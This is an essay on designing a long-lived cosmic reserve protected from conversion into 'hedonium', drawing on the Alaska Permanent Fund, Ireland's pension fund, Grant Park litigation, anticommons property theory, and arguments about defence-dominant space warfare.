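Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Officials may use the principal only for investments that produce income. Spending it on anything else would require another amendment, proposed by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and approved by a majority of voters. But the legislature can spend the fund's earnings by ordinary appropriation, and since 1982 it has used part of them to pay nearly every resident an annual dividend.

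In 1999 about 83 per cent of Alaskan voters opposed using fund earnings to pay for government, but the vote was only advisory. The pressure to use them became severe after oil prices fell in 2014 and left the state with large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, reducing it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A sitting state senator and two former ones sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017, holding that the dividend depended on the annual budget like other spending. A 2018 law then allowed the state to draw about 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, which has become the largest source of its general revenue. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have paid more than $3,000.

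Legislators spent the fund's earnings but never its constitutionally protected principal, and the fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025. They also twice moved $4 billion of earnings into the principal. This took only an ordinary vote, but removing the money would take a constitutional amendment. The founders of a reserve could copy this arrangement by making it easy for any later generation to add matter and hard to remove it.

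The constitution protects the number of dollars in the principal but not their purchasing power, which is an important gap. Offsetting inflation requires the legislature to vote to add money. If it stopped doing so and the principal did not otherwise grow, inflation of 2.5 per cent a year would halve the principal's real value in 28 years, even if no one spent a protected dollar. Similarly, protecting a reserve's mass in kilograms would not protect its usable energy, which would fall as its stars burned out.

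Ireland used ordinary legislation to protect its National Pensions Reserve Fund. An act passed in 2000 required the government to pay 1 per cent of gross national product into the fund each year and barred withdrawals before 2025. Independent commissioners decided how to invest the money. When the banking system came close to collapse, parliament passed an act in 2009 that let the finance minister direct the commissioners to invest in banks, and they had no power to refuse. By 2011 ministers had directed €20.7 billion into Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, most of what the fund had held. The later payments were part of a rescue programme in which the European Union and the International Monetary Fund also expected Ireland to contribute its own savings.

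The new law changed who chose the fund's investments and why, but it did not formally cancel the fund's purpose, since shares in a bank are an investment. The government completed the change in 2014, when it transferred the remaining assets to a fund for supporting economic activity and jobs in Ireland. A legislature could do something similar to a body that guards a reserve by leaving the body's mandate in place but letting somebody else give it orders.

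Resistance was weaker in Ireland than in Alaska, partly because the emergency was worse and partly because the beneficiaries had less reason to notice. Alaskans could see their dividend fall by half, but Irish workers had no personal accounts in the pension fund and would still receive a state pension if the money disappeared.

Much of the Irish loss proved reversible. The state sold its last shares in Bank of Ireland in 2022 and in Allied Irish Banks in 2025, recovering roughly what it had invested in the two. That comparison leaves out the cost of borrowing and the returns the money might have earned elsewhere. In 2024 the state created another long-term fund to help pay for ageing and other future costs. Money is easy to replace because one euro is as good as another. If the guardians of a reserve lent out a galaxy in an emergency and the borrower converted it, no later payment could restore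 that galaxy, though another might replace it as insurance if any were still within reach.

Alaska's legislators could meet their deficits from the fund's unprotected earnings, so they had little need to touch the principal, which the constitution protected. Ireland's fund, protected only by ordinary law, had no comparable source of income inside it. The difference in legal protection therefore doesn't fully explain why protection worked in Alaska and failed in Ireland. A reserve might be easier to defend if its guardians could release a steady amount of energy each year, such as some of the starlight that would otherwise be lost, while keeping the stored fuel out of reach. But as in Alaska, people would come to depend on the yearly amount, and they might seek more during a bad century.

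### Longer times and different opponents

The Antarctic ban had been in force for 28 years by 2026. If the hazard rate is constant, that record rules out only rates above roughly 11 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Yasuní and the two funds give founders little evidence about a period of 10,000 years and no direct evidence about a billion.

Some of the failures happened because the guardians were human. Ministers face elections, and they can spend money now and leave the cost to a successor. Longer-lived guardians would help with that problem, but they might not have saved Yasuní. The president who offered to protect the oil withdrew the offer himself six years later, so a new generation's values don't explain the reversal. He still needed the revenue, and the payments that were supposed to replace it had not arrived. An immortal guardian that wanted anything a reserve could supply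 might make the same choice.

The people who wanted these resources could usually have used something else. Ecuador offered to leave its oil in the ground for a price, and its government would have had much less reason to drill if donors had paid enough each year. Alaska could have introduced an income tax. A faction that wants to turn matter into happiness has no equivalent substitute, because anything outsiders offered it would also be matter or energy that it wanted to convert. Nor would it necessarily feel that it was taking something from later generations. Correa and the Irish ministers had to explain why they were breaking a promise, but a committed hedonist would expect the guardians to explain why they were leaving matter and energy unused.

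High costs may be the main reason Antarctica's minerals have not been mined, but a similar barrier would protect a reserve less. An oil company stays away when a barrel costs more to extract than buyers will pay. A hedonist would compare the energy needed to reach and dismantle a star with the energy the star could supply, and with advanced machinery the energy needed might be a minute fraction of the supply. Only a very distant or strongly defended reserve would take too much energy to be worth seizing.

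The most persistent defenders of Yasuní were people who lived there or nearby, and the Alaskans who objected most strongly were defending an annual payment. A reserve kept empty as insurance would have no residents to notice an intrusion or complain about it. Settlers would guard it better, at least while they preferred their homes to whatever a faction offered for them, but they would also use some of its fuel.

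## Dividing ownership and vetoes among many holders

President Correa could withdraw Ecuador's offer to leave its oil underground, and the Irish parliament could redirect the pension fund with a single act. But any one of 29 governments can refuse to lift the mining ban in Antarctica. The founders of a reserve could likewise divide control of it among many holders, such as settled star systems, religious orders, universities or AI systems.

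The founders could divide control of the reserve in two ways. With divided titles, each holder controls one part and can convert it without anyone's consent. With divided vetoes, nobody may convert any part unless many holders agree. Suppose the founders split the Milky Way into 100 districts of about two billion stars each. If one holder comes to favour converting the reserve into hedonium, it loses one district under divided titles and none under divided vetoes. If 99 holders favour conversion, only one district survives under divided titles, but all 100 survive if conversion requires unanimous consent.

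Titles suit founders who want room for different ways of living, since each community can run its own district if it can defend it. Founders who want insurance might accept losing some districts if enough matter remained for a second attempt. Anyone who wants nature left alone would prefer vetoes, because saving a star in one district does not make up for losing a star in another. Founders could also combine the designs by letting each community govern its own district but requiring everybody's consent to convert any of it.

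### A hundred independent holders

Suppose that each of the 100 holders has an independent 10 per cent chance of favouring conversion. If a single owner with the same chance held the whole reserve, there would be a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it. If each holder owns one of 100 districts, the average loss is still 10 per cent, but the chance of losing more than 20 districts is less than one in a thousand, and the chance of losing none is about one in 38,000. Under a unanimity rule, the reserve is lost only if all 100 holders favour conversion, which has a probability of one in 10<sup>100</sup>.

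Dividing ownership seems to protect the reserve less well over long periods because conversion is irreversible, so losses accumulate. If each remaining district faces a 10 per cent chance of conversion every century, about 35 of 100 districts will be left on average after 1,000 years. After 10,000 years, the chance that even one is left is about 0.3 per cent. With vetoes, conversion can happen only if all the holders favour it at the same time.

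If the holders judge independently, a simple majority rule would be nearly as safe as unanimity, because the chance that 51 or more would favour conversion is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>. The threshold matters much more if opinion shifts towards conversion. If each holder had a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, a majority rule would allow conversion 97 per cent of the time, while a three-quarters rule would allow it about once in 800 times. Unanimity would almost always block conversion even if each holder had a 90 per cent chance of favouring it, but it could block a justified release just as easily.

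### When holders change their minds together

We now add a 5 per cent chance that some common influence persuades all the holders to favour conversion. Otherwise, each still has an independent 10 per cent chance of favouring it.

| Design | Chance of total loss, independent holders | Chance of total loss, with common influence | Average share lost, with common influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 10% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
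| 100 divided titles | Almost 0 | 5% | 14.5% |
| 100 vetoes, unanimity rule | Almost 0 | 5% | 5% |

Adding holders cannot bring the chance of total loss below 5 per cent. With a unanimity rule, two holders reduce it to about 6 per cent and three to about 5.1 per cent, so the other 97 add almost no protection. Halving the chance of the common influence would lower the risk more than adding a million holders. If the influence had a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each century, the reserve would have a half-life of at most about 1,350 years, however many holders it had.

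These figures assume that the influence reaches everybody. If it instead persuaded each holder independently with a probability of 95 per cent, there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 would resist. That would be enough to protect the reserve under a unanimity rule, but a majority rule would almost always fail. Unanimity is therefore most useful against pressure that persuades almost all holders but not every one.

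MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) gives examples of pressures that have brought separate communities into line. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US federal government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. British pressure similarly led many countries to abolish slave trading and slavery. If hedonists controlled most of the matter outside the reserve, they could put similar pressure on every holder. The essay also raises the possibility that some ideas are so potent that people who merely consider them are likely to adopt them and unlikely to give them up. A veto would be safe from such an idea only if its holder never encountered it or was immune to it.

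Holders' views might also diverge even if the founders did nothing to cause it. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about what pleasure is and which physical structures produce it most efficiently. Founders could use such disagreements by requiring holders who consent to name the exact design of hedonium they would allow. A hundred hedonists might then veto one another's designs, at least until they agreed to divide the reserve.

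### Choosing the holders

Founders should look for holders who oppose conversion for different reasons. Proof that hedonium works could change the vote of every holder who wanted the reserve only in case it didn't, but it wouldn't change the vote of a holder who wanted to keep its home.

Institutions with similar values can also change in the same direction if they choose their leaders in the same way. A hundred elected governments may all follow the same change in public opinion. A university that appoints its own governors might resist that change, but it could be more vulnerable to a fashion among academics. For the same reason, founders might choose biological people, uploaded people and several AI systems with different training as holders. Copies of one mind would add little protection, since an argument that persuaded one would probably persuade the others. Holders would also need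 different advisers, because one faulty AI system that advised all of them could mislead them all.

A small group of very different holders can be safer than a large group of similar ones. Five holders who each have an independent 20 per cent chance of favouring conversion will all favour it about 0.03 per cent of the time. The 100 holders in the table are each less likely to favour conversion, but because they share a common influence, total loss is more than 150 times as likely. Holders this different would have trouble agreeing on anything else, such as repairs to the boundary, so founders would want to confine the vetoes to conversion.

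Communities that hold vetoes may differ at the founding but become alike as they trade, intermarry and adopt the same technology. One remedy is to compare how holders vote on many unrelated questions. If two nearly always agreed, a court could treat them as a single holder and give one of their vetoes to somebody else. But holders could disguise their agreement, and a faction that controlled the court could replace holders it disliked. Fixing the list of holders at the founding would prevent this abuse, but it would also prevent the court from reassigning vetoes when holders become alike.

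### Using vetoes to keep land open

A unanimity rule protects a reserve by making agreement difficult, though property lawyers usually regard that difficulty as a defect. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) describes how a resource can go unused when too many people can exclude others from it. Heller's best-known example is the empty storefronts of Moscow after the fall of the Soviet Union. An anticommons is the reverse of a commons, where nobody can exclude anyone and people overuse what they share. Heller warns that once an anticommons exists, collecting the scattered rights into something usable "can be brutal and slow".

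Bargaining often fails in an anticommons because each holder can demand a large share of the gain. Suppose a project is worth 100 and needs ten consents. Every holder knows the project is worth nothing without their consent, so each might ask for 15. The demands total 150, which is more than the project is worth, so the developer gives up.

Bell and Parchomovsky (2003), in *Of Property and Antiproperty*, propose to create this problem deliberately. They argue that governments can be poor guardians of open land, and mention 70 acres in Nevada that a federal agency sold for $763,000 to a developer, who resold them the next day for $4.6 million. A park's benefits are spread thinly over the public, while the gains from building on it go to a few people who can lobby for them. Central Park in New York has not been built over, they suggest, partly because the owners of the luxury buildings around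 it have a valuable view to protect. Bell and Parchomovsky would turn such owners' political influence into a legal right to forbid development, which they call antiproperty. They would give this right to so many neighbours that a developer could hardly ever acquire all the rights.

The people of a settled star system might want the reserved systems around them left unconverted, since conversion machinery close by would endanger their homes. Their vetoes would then protect something they could see and use, as well as a principle their ancestors had adopted.

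### Grant Park in Chicago

Nineteenth-century American courts applied a rule very close to antiproperty long before Bell and Parchomovsky proposed it. People who owned land beside a public space could sue to stop uses that broke the terms on which it had been set aside. *Private Rights in Public Lands* (Kearney and Merrill, 2011) traces how this rule worked at Grant Park, on Chicago's lakefront. An early map carried a promise that the land would remain "vacant of buildings" forever. Aaron Montgomery Ward, who ran a mail-order business across the street, went to court from 1890 to 1910 to enforce it. He won four major cases in the Illinois Supreme Court and stopped the construction of an armoury and a natural history museum. The park now covers 319 acres, most of them still open.

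Ward protected the park mainly because he owned valuable property beside it. He fought against circuses and storage sheds but accepted a temporary post office opposite his building while his company was the postal service's largest customer. His campaign ended when he sold the property. He had spent about $50,000 on litigation, or roughly $1.1 million in 2011 dollars, far more than any other owner was willing to pay. Kearney and Merrill conclude that a system like this may depend on having at least one rather fanatical owner, because most neighbours will leave the expense to someone else.

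They still prefer a veto that costs something to use, since free vetoes would let any neighbour block a public lavatory. Even though lawsuits were costly, Ward's victories held up every plan for a new concert pavilion for three decades. For a reserve, the founders could require holders to go to court over minor matters but treat silence as refusal when someone proposes conversion, because a faction could otherwise finish converting a district before anyone had hired a lawyer.

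The city eventually got around the vetoes by persuading a court to reduce the number of people who held them. Before it built Millennium Park in a corner of Grant Park, it obtained consent from the 15 owners directly opposite or diagonally across from the site. In 2000 a judge ruled that it needed no one else's consent. Kearney and Merrill think the ruling was almost certainly wrong, because Ward had won a case about a museum site five blocks from his property. But the new park cost $370 million, and a court would probably now reject a challenge as too late. Founders of a reserve would need to specify exactly who holds a veto, since a court that favored conversion could otherwise reduce 100 vetoes to 15.

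Courts can also cancel vetoes. In 1910 the Illinois Supreme Court decided by only four votes to three that the park authorities could not take Ward's right through eminent domain, the government's power to buy property without the owner's consent. Kearney and Merrill doubt that a court would follow that decision today. In 1970 the Illinois Supreme Court stopped applying the rule to parks, dismissing it in a few lines. *A Time to Preserve* discusses a similar threat to perpetual conservation easements, which are permanent restrictions on land use. Courts can end them when conditions have changed, and Brown argues that more private parties should have the right to defend them. That would help if a government were unwilling to enforce a reserve, but a judge could still end the restriction if they thought a proven theory of hedonium counted as a change of conditions.

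Bell and Parchomovsky would combine antiproperty with a carefully designed law of compulsory purchase to balance conservation with development. Such a law would endanger a reserve, because if the government could override a veto by paying for the holder's loss, a faction that expected an enormous gain from conversion could easily afford the payment.

### Buyouts, mergers and old consents

Bell and Parchomovsky's design relies heavily on the difficulty of making a deal with many people, and advanced technology may remove that difficulty. Forethought expects superintelligent delegates to find mutually beneficial trades with very little effort and write contracts that nobody can break. A hedonist faction could then offer every holder an equal payment under a contract that took effect only if all 100 signed. If the holders believed the offer was final, none would gain by demanding more. *The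 Tragedy of the Anticommons*, in The Wealth of the Commons, notes that close-knit owners can sometimes organize to overcome the problem even without such technology. The vetoes would then protect the reserve only if holders were unwilling to sell, though under a unanimity rule one holder who refused at any price would be enough.

Founders could make the vetoes unsellable. In Bell and Parchomovsky's proposal, a veto stays attached to a piece of land, so nobody can buy it separately, but it passes to whoever buys the land. A stricter law could forbid holders to transfer a veto in any form. It would also need to forbid them to accept payment for not using a veto, since a buyer who wants conversion could pay for that instead of buying the veto. The payment could be a gift to the holder's children or a favourable trade agreement years later.

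In ordinary elections, a secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. It gives no such protection under a unanimity rule, because a proposal passes only if everyone supports it. A faction can therefore promise to pay all the holders on the day the reserve is released. A continuing benefit from the reserve, like Alaska's annual dividend, would raise the price of the holders' consent, though a faction with enough resources could still pay it.

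A few holders can also accumulate most of the vetoes. A family might inherit several districts, or a rich community might buy neighbouring ones. If such mergers halved the number of separate holders every thousand years, 100 holders would become one in less than 7,000 years. The founders could require any holder who acquired a second veto to give it to a newcomer, but they would have to watch for buyers who used nominal owners to hide their purchases. They would also need a rule for holders who died out. If a veto lapsed with its holder, a faction could weaken the reserve by killing holders, so it would be safer to count a missing holder's vote as a refusal.

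Old consents at Grant Park suggest another weakness. In 1892 a group of owners agreed to let the Art Institute of Chicago build in the park. About forty years later, a court held that their consent bound later owners and covered enlargements the museum needed as it grew. The Art Institute has since filled nearly all the ground the ruling allowed it.

A unanimity rule would eventually fail if consents were permanent. Suppose that each holder who hasn't yet consented to conversion has a 10 per cent chance of doing so every century. If consents never expired, the last of the 100 holders would sign after about 5,000 years on average, even if most of the early signers' descendants had changed their minds. If each consent lapsed after a century, all 100 would have to sign in the same century, and the average wait would be about 10<sup>100</sup> centuries. The founders could easily include an expiry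 date, and in this example it matters far more than the number of holders.

### Trade that keeps the reserve, and trade that sells it

People with different values can gain from a moral trade, in which each side gets what it cares about most. Forethought describes one that would produce much the same division as Bostrom's preserve. A majority with common-sense values keeps the Milky Way, and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants, because one galaxy is enough for the majority and the utilitarians do not mind where the wellbeing is.

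Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares a similar bargain with a fight in a hypothetical dispute between people who want to reduce wild animal suffering and deep ecologists, who want to leave nature alone. Each side can expect 50 units of value from a winner-takes-all contest. If the animal welfarists use only the methods that least offend the ecologists, each side can have 60 for certain. A reserve offers hedonists a comparable benefit if a war over the Milky Way would use up more of their energy than the Milky Way could supply.

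The bargain may weaken once the hedonists hold the other galaxies and no longer need the majority's agreement. Unbreakable contracts would solve this if a civilization could make them. Otherwise the hedonists should receive their galaxies gradually, so that attacking the reserve would always risk the galaxies they had yet to receive.

Trade can also end a reserve if its holders begin to value something else more. Forethought points out that some people, once they are very rich, have satisfied their more limited wants and value each additional unit of resources about as much as the last. Such a holder might trade a district for power or longer life elsewhere. Impatience makes a sale more likely, because someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year values a district 1,000 years from now about 1/21,000 as much as a district today. A patient faction could therefore buy consent to a distant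 conversion for very little, unless the rules made consents expire before the conversion.

The best holders would be people who already get everything they want from their district, since they would have little reason to trade it away. Some people with more expansive values would also refuse to sell. Forethought thinks that two groups who value resources without limit will rarely find a good compromise, because each wants to use all the matter in its own way. For example, a holder who wanted to fill the universe with temples would gain little by selling to hedonists, but might well try to take the neighbouring districts.

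People who benefit from the reserve without holding part of it also have no say in a sale. Selling a district that serves as insurance slightly reduces everyone's chance of recovering from a mistake, but the seller considers only their own share of that loss. A faction can exploit this incentive one district at a time if titles are divided, whereas if each holder has a veto, a single holder who cares about the insurance can stop the sale.

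### Threats against holders

A faction might threaten holders instead of paying them. In an example from Forethought, Alice does not care about animals but Bob does, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Bob will probably think the threat made the world worse, whether or not he gives in. A faction outside the reserve could threaten to create a trillion suffering minds unless the holders consented to conversion. Hedonists would normally consider creating such minds terrible, but they might make the threat if they expected the holders to yield and thought the gain was large enough.

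Vetoes protect better than titles against a threat to one holder. Someone who controls a district can surrender it immediately, so threatening that person may work. A holder with only one of 100 vetoes cannot deliver the reserve, and everyone knows this. But a threat to create suffering can be directed at all the holders together, and if they are all compassionate, it becomes a common influence like those in the table. Founders could guard against this by including some holders who would not respond to such threats, though they might dislike giving a veto to someone indifferent to suffering.

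If titles were divided, a holder could also threaten to convert a district unless people who valued the reserve paid to protect it. If they paid once, other holders would have a reason to make the same demand. Requiring general consent for conversion would prevent such threats.

Holders could refuse to yield to any threat, and a faction that believed them would have nothing to gain by making one. A faction that did not believe them might make a threat and then carry it out so that its later threats would be credible. Forethought warns that, on moral views that give great weight to suffering, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because knowledge of it can make threats more likely. They are unsure whether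 rival groups could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether such a system would last.

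## Distance and physical defence

A legal veto stops working once its holder gives in or a court cancels it. An attacker who ignored the law would still have to reach the reserve, and crossing the distance might take too many resources. Technology is defence-dominant when holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, argues that this would be the case in wars between mature galactic civilizations.

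Millidge, an AI researcher who warns that he is not a physicist, imagines two civilizations, one holding the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each controls all its galaxy's energy and has invented everything useful that known physics allows. Their resources are roughly equal, and nothing travels faster than light.

### Beams, projectiles and invasion fleets

The attacker could surround its stars with solar collectors and combine their output into a laser, whose power Millidge puts at 10<sup>35</sup> watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so the beam could do it in about a thousandth of a second. (Millidge says ten microseconds, which doesn't follow from his figures, but the difference hardly affects the argument.) The defender would get no warning, because no signal could arrive before the beam.

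The attacker would struggle to aim because it sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably enough to hit, but a habitat with engines can change course. If it changes its speed by one metre per second, less than walking pace, just after the light used to aim the beam leaves it, it will end up about 1,000 times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the Sun, ignoring the galaxy's gravity. Covering a disc of that radius with spots 300 kilometres in radius would take nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> shots. At a thousand shots a second, the attacker would need about nine million years to be sure of hitting one habitat.

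An attacker could accelerate a projectile to 90 per cent of the speed of light and fit it with sensors and small engines, so that it could select a target and steer towards it during its approach. But light from the launch would reach the defender first. If the projectile travels d light years at a fraction v of the speed of light, the defender has d(1/v − 1) years between seeing the launch and being hit.

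| Distance | Age of a beam's aiming information on arrival | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light years (a neighbouring star) | 8 years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 50,000 light years (within the galaxy) | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 510 years |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |

To get this much warning, the defender has to notice the launch, which the attacker would try to hide among its other industrial activity while keeping the projectile cold and dark. If the defender first saw the projectile one light-hour away, it would have less than seven minutes of warning. Millidge would therefore put telescopes and radar far outside the galaxy and scatter dust along the likely routes, since a fast object hitting dust gives off light. The defender can then use lasers to blind the projectile's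 sensors and boil material off one side, which pushes it off course. It doesn't have to destroy the projectile, because space is so empty that one that misses will probably hit nothing else.

An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives, and if it brakes with rockets, it has to carry the fuel all the way. A ship slowing from 90 per cent of light speed, with exhaust moving at a tenth of light speed, would need to start braking with a mass of about 2.5 million kilograms for every kilogram that stopped. The exhaust would also point at the defenders, and Millidge expects it to be visible for thousands of years. The fleet would then be millions of years from its own supplies and facing a civilization with all its factories nearby.

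### Disputed physics

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned review of Millidge's essay, accepts his conclusion but disputes several of the steps. It objects that a laser a few thousand kilometres across would spread over millions of kilometres before it reached the Milky Way. That is right, but the review greatly overestimates the size required. Millidge calculates that a telescope array 100 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance could make out details one kilometre across in Andromeda. By the same optics, an array about a third as wide as the Earth-Sun distance could focus on a spot 300 kilometres in radius. Collectors around a single star could be that far apart, so the beam remains a serious weapon.

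The review also estimates that deflecting a projectile of a billion kilograms would take about 10<sup>20</sup> joules, much more than the gentle nudge that Millidge describes. But accelerating the same projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so the defender would still use only a millionth as much energy as the attacker. The defender's advantage over a whole war would be smaller, because the defender also needs sensors and will sometimes miss.

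Two other corrections seem sound. Millidge suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but its gravity would bend light around it and could concentrate the beam on the people hiding there. A fleet could also brake with a magnetic sail, which pushes against the thin gas between galaxies and needs no fuel. Millidge mentions such sails himself and says the drag would make them glow, so the fleet might save fuel but would still have trouble arriving unseen.

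### Whether the assumptions fit a reserve

Equal resources are the least realistic assumption for Bostrom's preserve, because one galaxy would face a civilization that held nearly all the others. Wiblin (2026) presented Millidge's argument in a video for 80,000 Hours, and a reader replied that an attacker with far more resources could overwhelm the defences with numbers. This is probably true, since an attacker with a billion times the defender's resources can still win even if attacking takes a million times as many resources as defending.

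A hedonist faction would also consider whether it would gain more from a victory than it used up in the war. Punishment would hardly matter to a faction with so much to gain, but a war would use matter and energy that it could have turned into hedonium. If attacking takes A times as much energy as defending, and the guardians spend a fraction f of the galaxy's usable energy on defence, an attacker who has to match them spends the usable energy of A × f galaxies to gain at most one galaxy. When A is 100, the guardians can make conquest a net loss by spending just over 1 per cent of the galaxy's usable energy. Millidge makes the same point about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would end up with more of them by converting its own galaxy than by invading its neighbours.

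This deterrent works only against people who want to use what they capture. Someone who thought the reserve contained more suffering than happiness might be content to destroy it, and Millidge accepts that an attacker with ideological motives could keep up a bombardment indefinitely. In *Xenology*, an older book on extraterrestrial civilizations, Robert Freitas estimates that about 10<sup>20</sup> joules of neutron radiation could kill everyone on the Earth's land surface. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a millionth of a second. Freitas concludes that a galactic civilization would find interstellar warfare "rather trivial". His example is a fixed planet, which Millidge also thinks would be nearly impossible to protect, but they disagree about whether a civilization would still be living on planets.

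Millidge's defender also has to be ready before the war begins. A young civilization that still depended on collectors around its stars could lose most of its industry in the first attack. The guardians of a new reserve would be in that position while they built their sensors and moved their habitats, and they would not know if a beam were already on its way.

He also assumes that no enemy machines are already inside the galaxy. An attacker's best long-term hope would be a small self-replicating probe that slipped through, gathered material and built weapons at close range. In a fully settled galaxy, the probe would struggle to find unused material. A reserve has plenty, especially if its founders kept it empty, and few inhabitants to notice a new factory. The guardians would have to watch billions of unused star systems to get the protection that a normal civilization gets from occupying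 its own territory.

Unknown physics could change the result in either direction. Wormholes might let an attacker send a fleet without a long supply line, as Wiblin's reader pointed out, though defenders could also use them. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a bubble of the more stable state, once started, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether a civilization could start one. A hedonist would have no reason to start one, since it would destroy the hedonium too. But distance would give the reserve little protection from someone who wanted to end all experience.

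Military writers sometimes reach the opposite conclusion about space, but most of them are discussing wars between today's states. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that the attacker has the advantage because defenders in space cannot hide, fortify their positions or stay close to their supply bases. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and the factories that could replace them are on Earth. Millidge's defenders move unpredictably and have their factories with them. Kleitz's argument would still apply to an unoccupied reserve whose guardians lived elsewhere, because they would also be fighting far from their supplies.

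### Claiming the reserve early

Defence-dominance protects whoever holds a place, regardless of how they got it. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that if star systems are easy to defend, the first owners or their heirs could keep them indefinitely. Some might sell or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. If settlers could claim whatever they reached, the groups most powerful when settlement began would stay powerful. If star systems were auctioned instead, the richest would gain the same advantage.

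The founders would therefore have to set the reserve aside before hedonists settled it. If they tried later, they would face an attacker's disadvantages, and much of what they won back might already be hedonium. MacAskill thinks large-scale settlement could begin soon after AI systems start to accelerate technological progress. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to every reachable galaxy. A civilization could lose its chance to establish a reserve by launching those craft without instructions to leave anything alone.

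The founders would need more than a claim to the reserve. They would need guardians there before anyone else arrived, because defenders have the advantage only if they are already in place. Millidge expects the wars that do occur to come early, when rival settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time. The rush to settle could therefore be the most dangerous period in the reserve's history, and the founders would face it with the least experience and the weakest defences.

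### People who are already inside

Distance doesn't protect the reserve from residents who change their minds. A settler who comes to believe in hedonism is already there and can start by converting the nearest asteroid. Outsiders can also try to persuade the settlers. A radio signal carrying an argument from Andromeda needs far less energy than a projectile and doesn't have to slow down on arrival. Millidge leaves such persuasion out of his analysis and assumes that each civilization is largely united and constantly corrects errors in its members' thinking.

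He also finds that the defender's advantage almost disappears in a war between neighbouring stars or within a divided galaxy. This is because, as the table shows, an attacker four light years away aims its beams with information only eight years out of date, and the warning of a projectile falls from 278,000 years to five months. If the founders gave each community its own district, a community that turned to hedonism could threaten its neighbours at this range. Any advantage defenders still had would then help the hedonists hold the districts they had taken, which they would need to do only until the conversion was finished.

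### Conversion before help arrives

Guards cannot respond to a breach until light from it reaches them. If the nearest guard post is d light years away and its ships travel at a fraction v of the speed of light, the light takes d years to arrive and the ships take another d/v years to reach the breach, for a total delay of d(1 + 1/v) years. At 90 per cent of light speed, guards 1,000 light years away would arrive after about 2,100 years. They could stop a conversion that took a million years, but if it took a century, they would find the star system already converted into hedonium, and destroying it might mean killing the minds inside.

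To arrive within a century, the guardians would need a post within about 47 light years of every star. If the Milky Way is a disc 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick, they would need at least 18 million posts, even if their coverage never overlapped. If conversion always took a million years, a single post could protect the whole galaxy. The guardians would therefore need far fewer posts if conversion were slow, but they could not count on that once someone invented faster machinery.

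Each post would have to act without asking for instructions, since sending a question to the galactic centre, 25,000 light years away, and receiving an answer would take 50,000 years. A post with the weapons to stop a breach could also commit one, and its neighbours might not find out for decades.

### Scattering the stars

Millidge's best defence is to dismantle the stars, whose positions an enemy can always predict, and divide their hydrogen among billions of mobile habitats, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Founders who wanted insurance might welcome this, since it also stores the energy that burning stars waste. Settlers could live in the habitats if they were willing to give up planets. But if the founders wanted to leave nature alone, the guardians would destroy everything the reserve was meant to save.

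Scattering also has drawbacks for the people who live this way. Large minds work faster when their parts are close together, but a dense cluster of computers is a good target. Millidge's civilization cannot gather when a threat appears, because a beam might already be on its way, so it has to accept slower communication and use fuel to change course, possibly forever.

The founders could try to protect untouched stars by placing mobile defences in the space between them. They would have to dismantle some stars for fuel but could leave most alone. This strategy might work against a hedonist who wanted only the matter, since they would gain little by firing at an empty planet. But the planets would still be exposed to anyone who threatened to burn them unless the guardians surrendered, and an enemy would have more reason to make that threat if the guardians cared more about the wilderness.

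### Regions that lose contact

The accelerating expansion of space would eventually protect a reserve completely from most outsiders. According to Ord, about three galaxies a year already pass permanently out of our reach, because even light sent after that point would never arrive. Once the Local Group is cut off, in about 150 billion years, no fleet or beam from another group could reach it.

Andromeda is also in the Local Group, and Ord expects it to have merged with the Milky Way by then, so a reserve of the Milky Way alone would end up mixed with whatever Andromeda had become. If hedonists had converted Andromeda, the reserve would have lost the empty space that once marked its boundary, along with most of its warning time. The founders would do better to reserve the whole Local Group, since its 55 galaxies are only about one 360-millionth of the galaxies the hedonists could reach.

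The reserve would have to survive until then by other means. Even if it had a 50% chance of surviving each billion years, its chance of lasting 150 billion would be about one in 10<sup>45</sup>. Choosing a reserve billions of light years away would cut it off from our galaxy sooner, but hedonists in neighbouring galaxy groups could still attack it.

Isolation also ends supervision. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a distant colony could ever exchange with home. Olson treats the radius of the affectable universe, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. A ship travelling to a colony at distance R uses up R/v of it, and each message afterwards uses up R. The colony can therefore exchange n messages, one after another, only if

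R/v + nR ≤ 16.6 billion light years.

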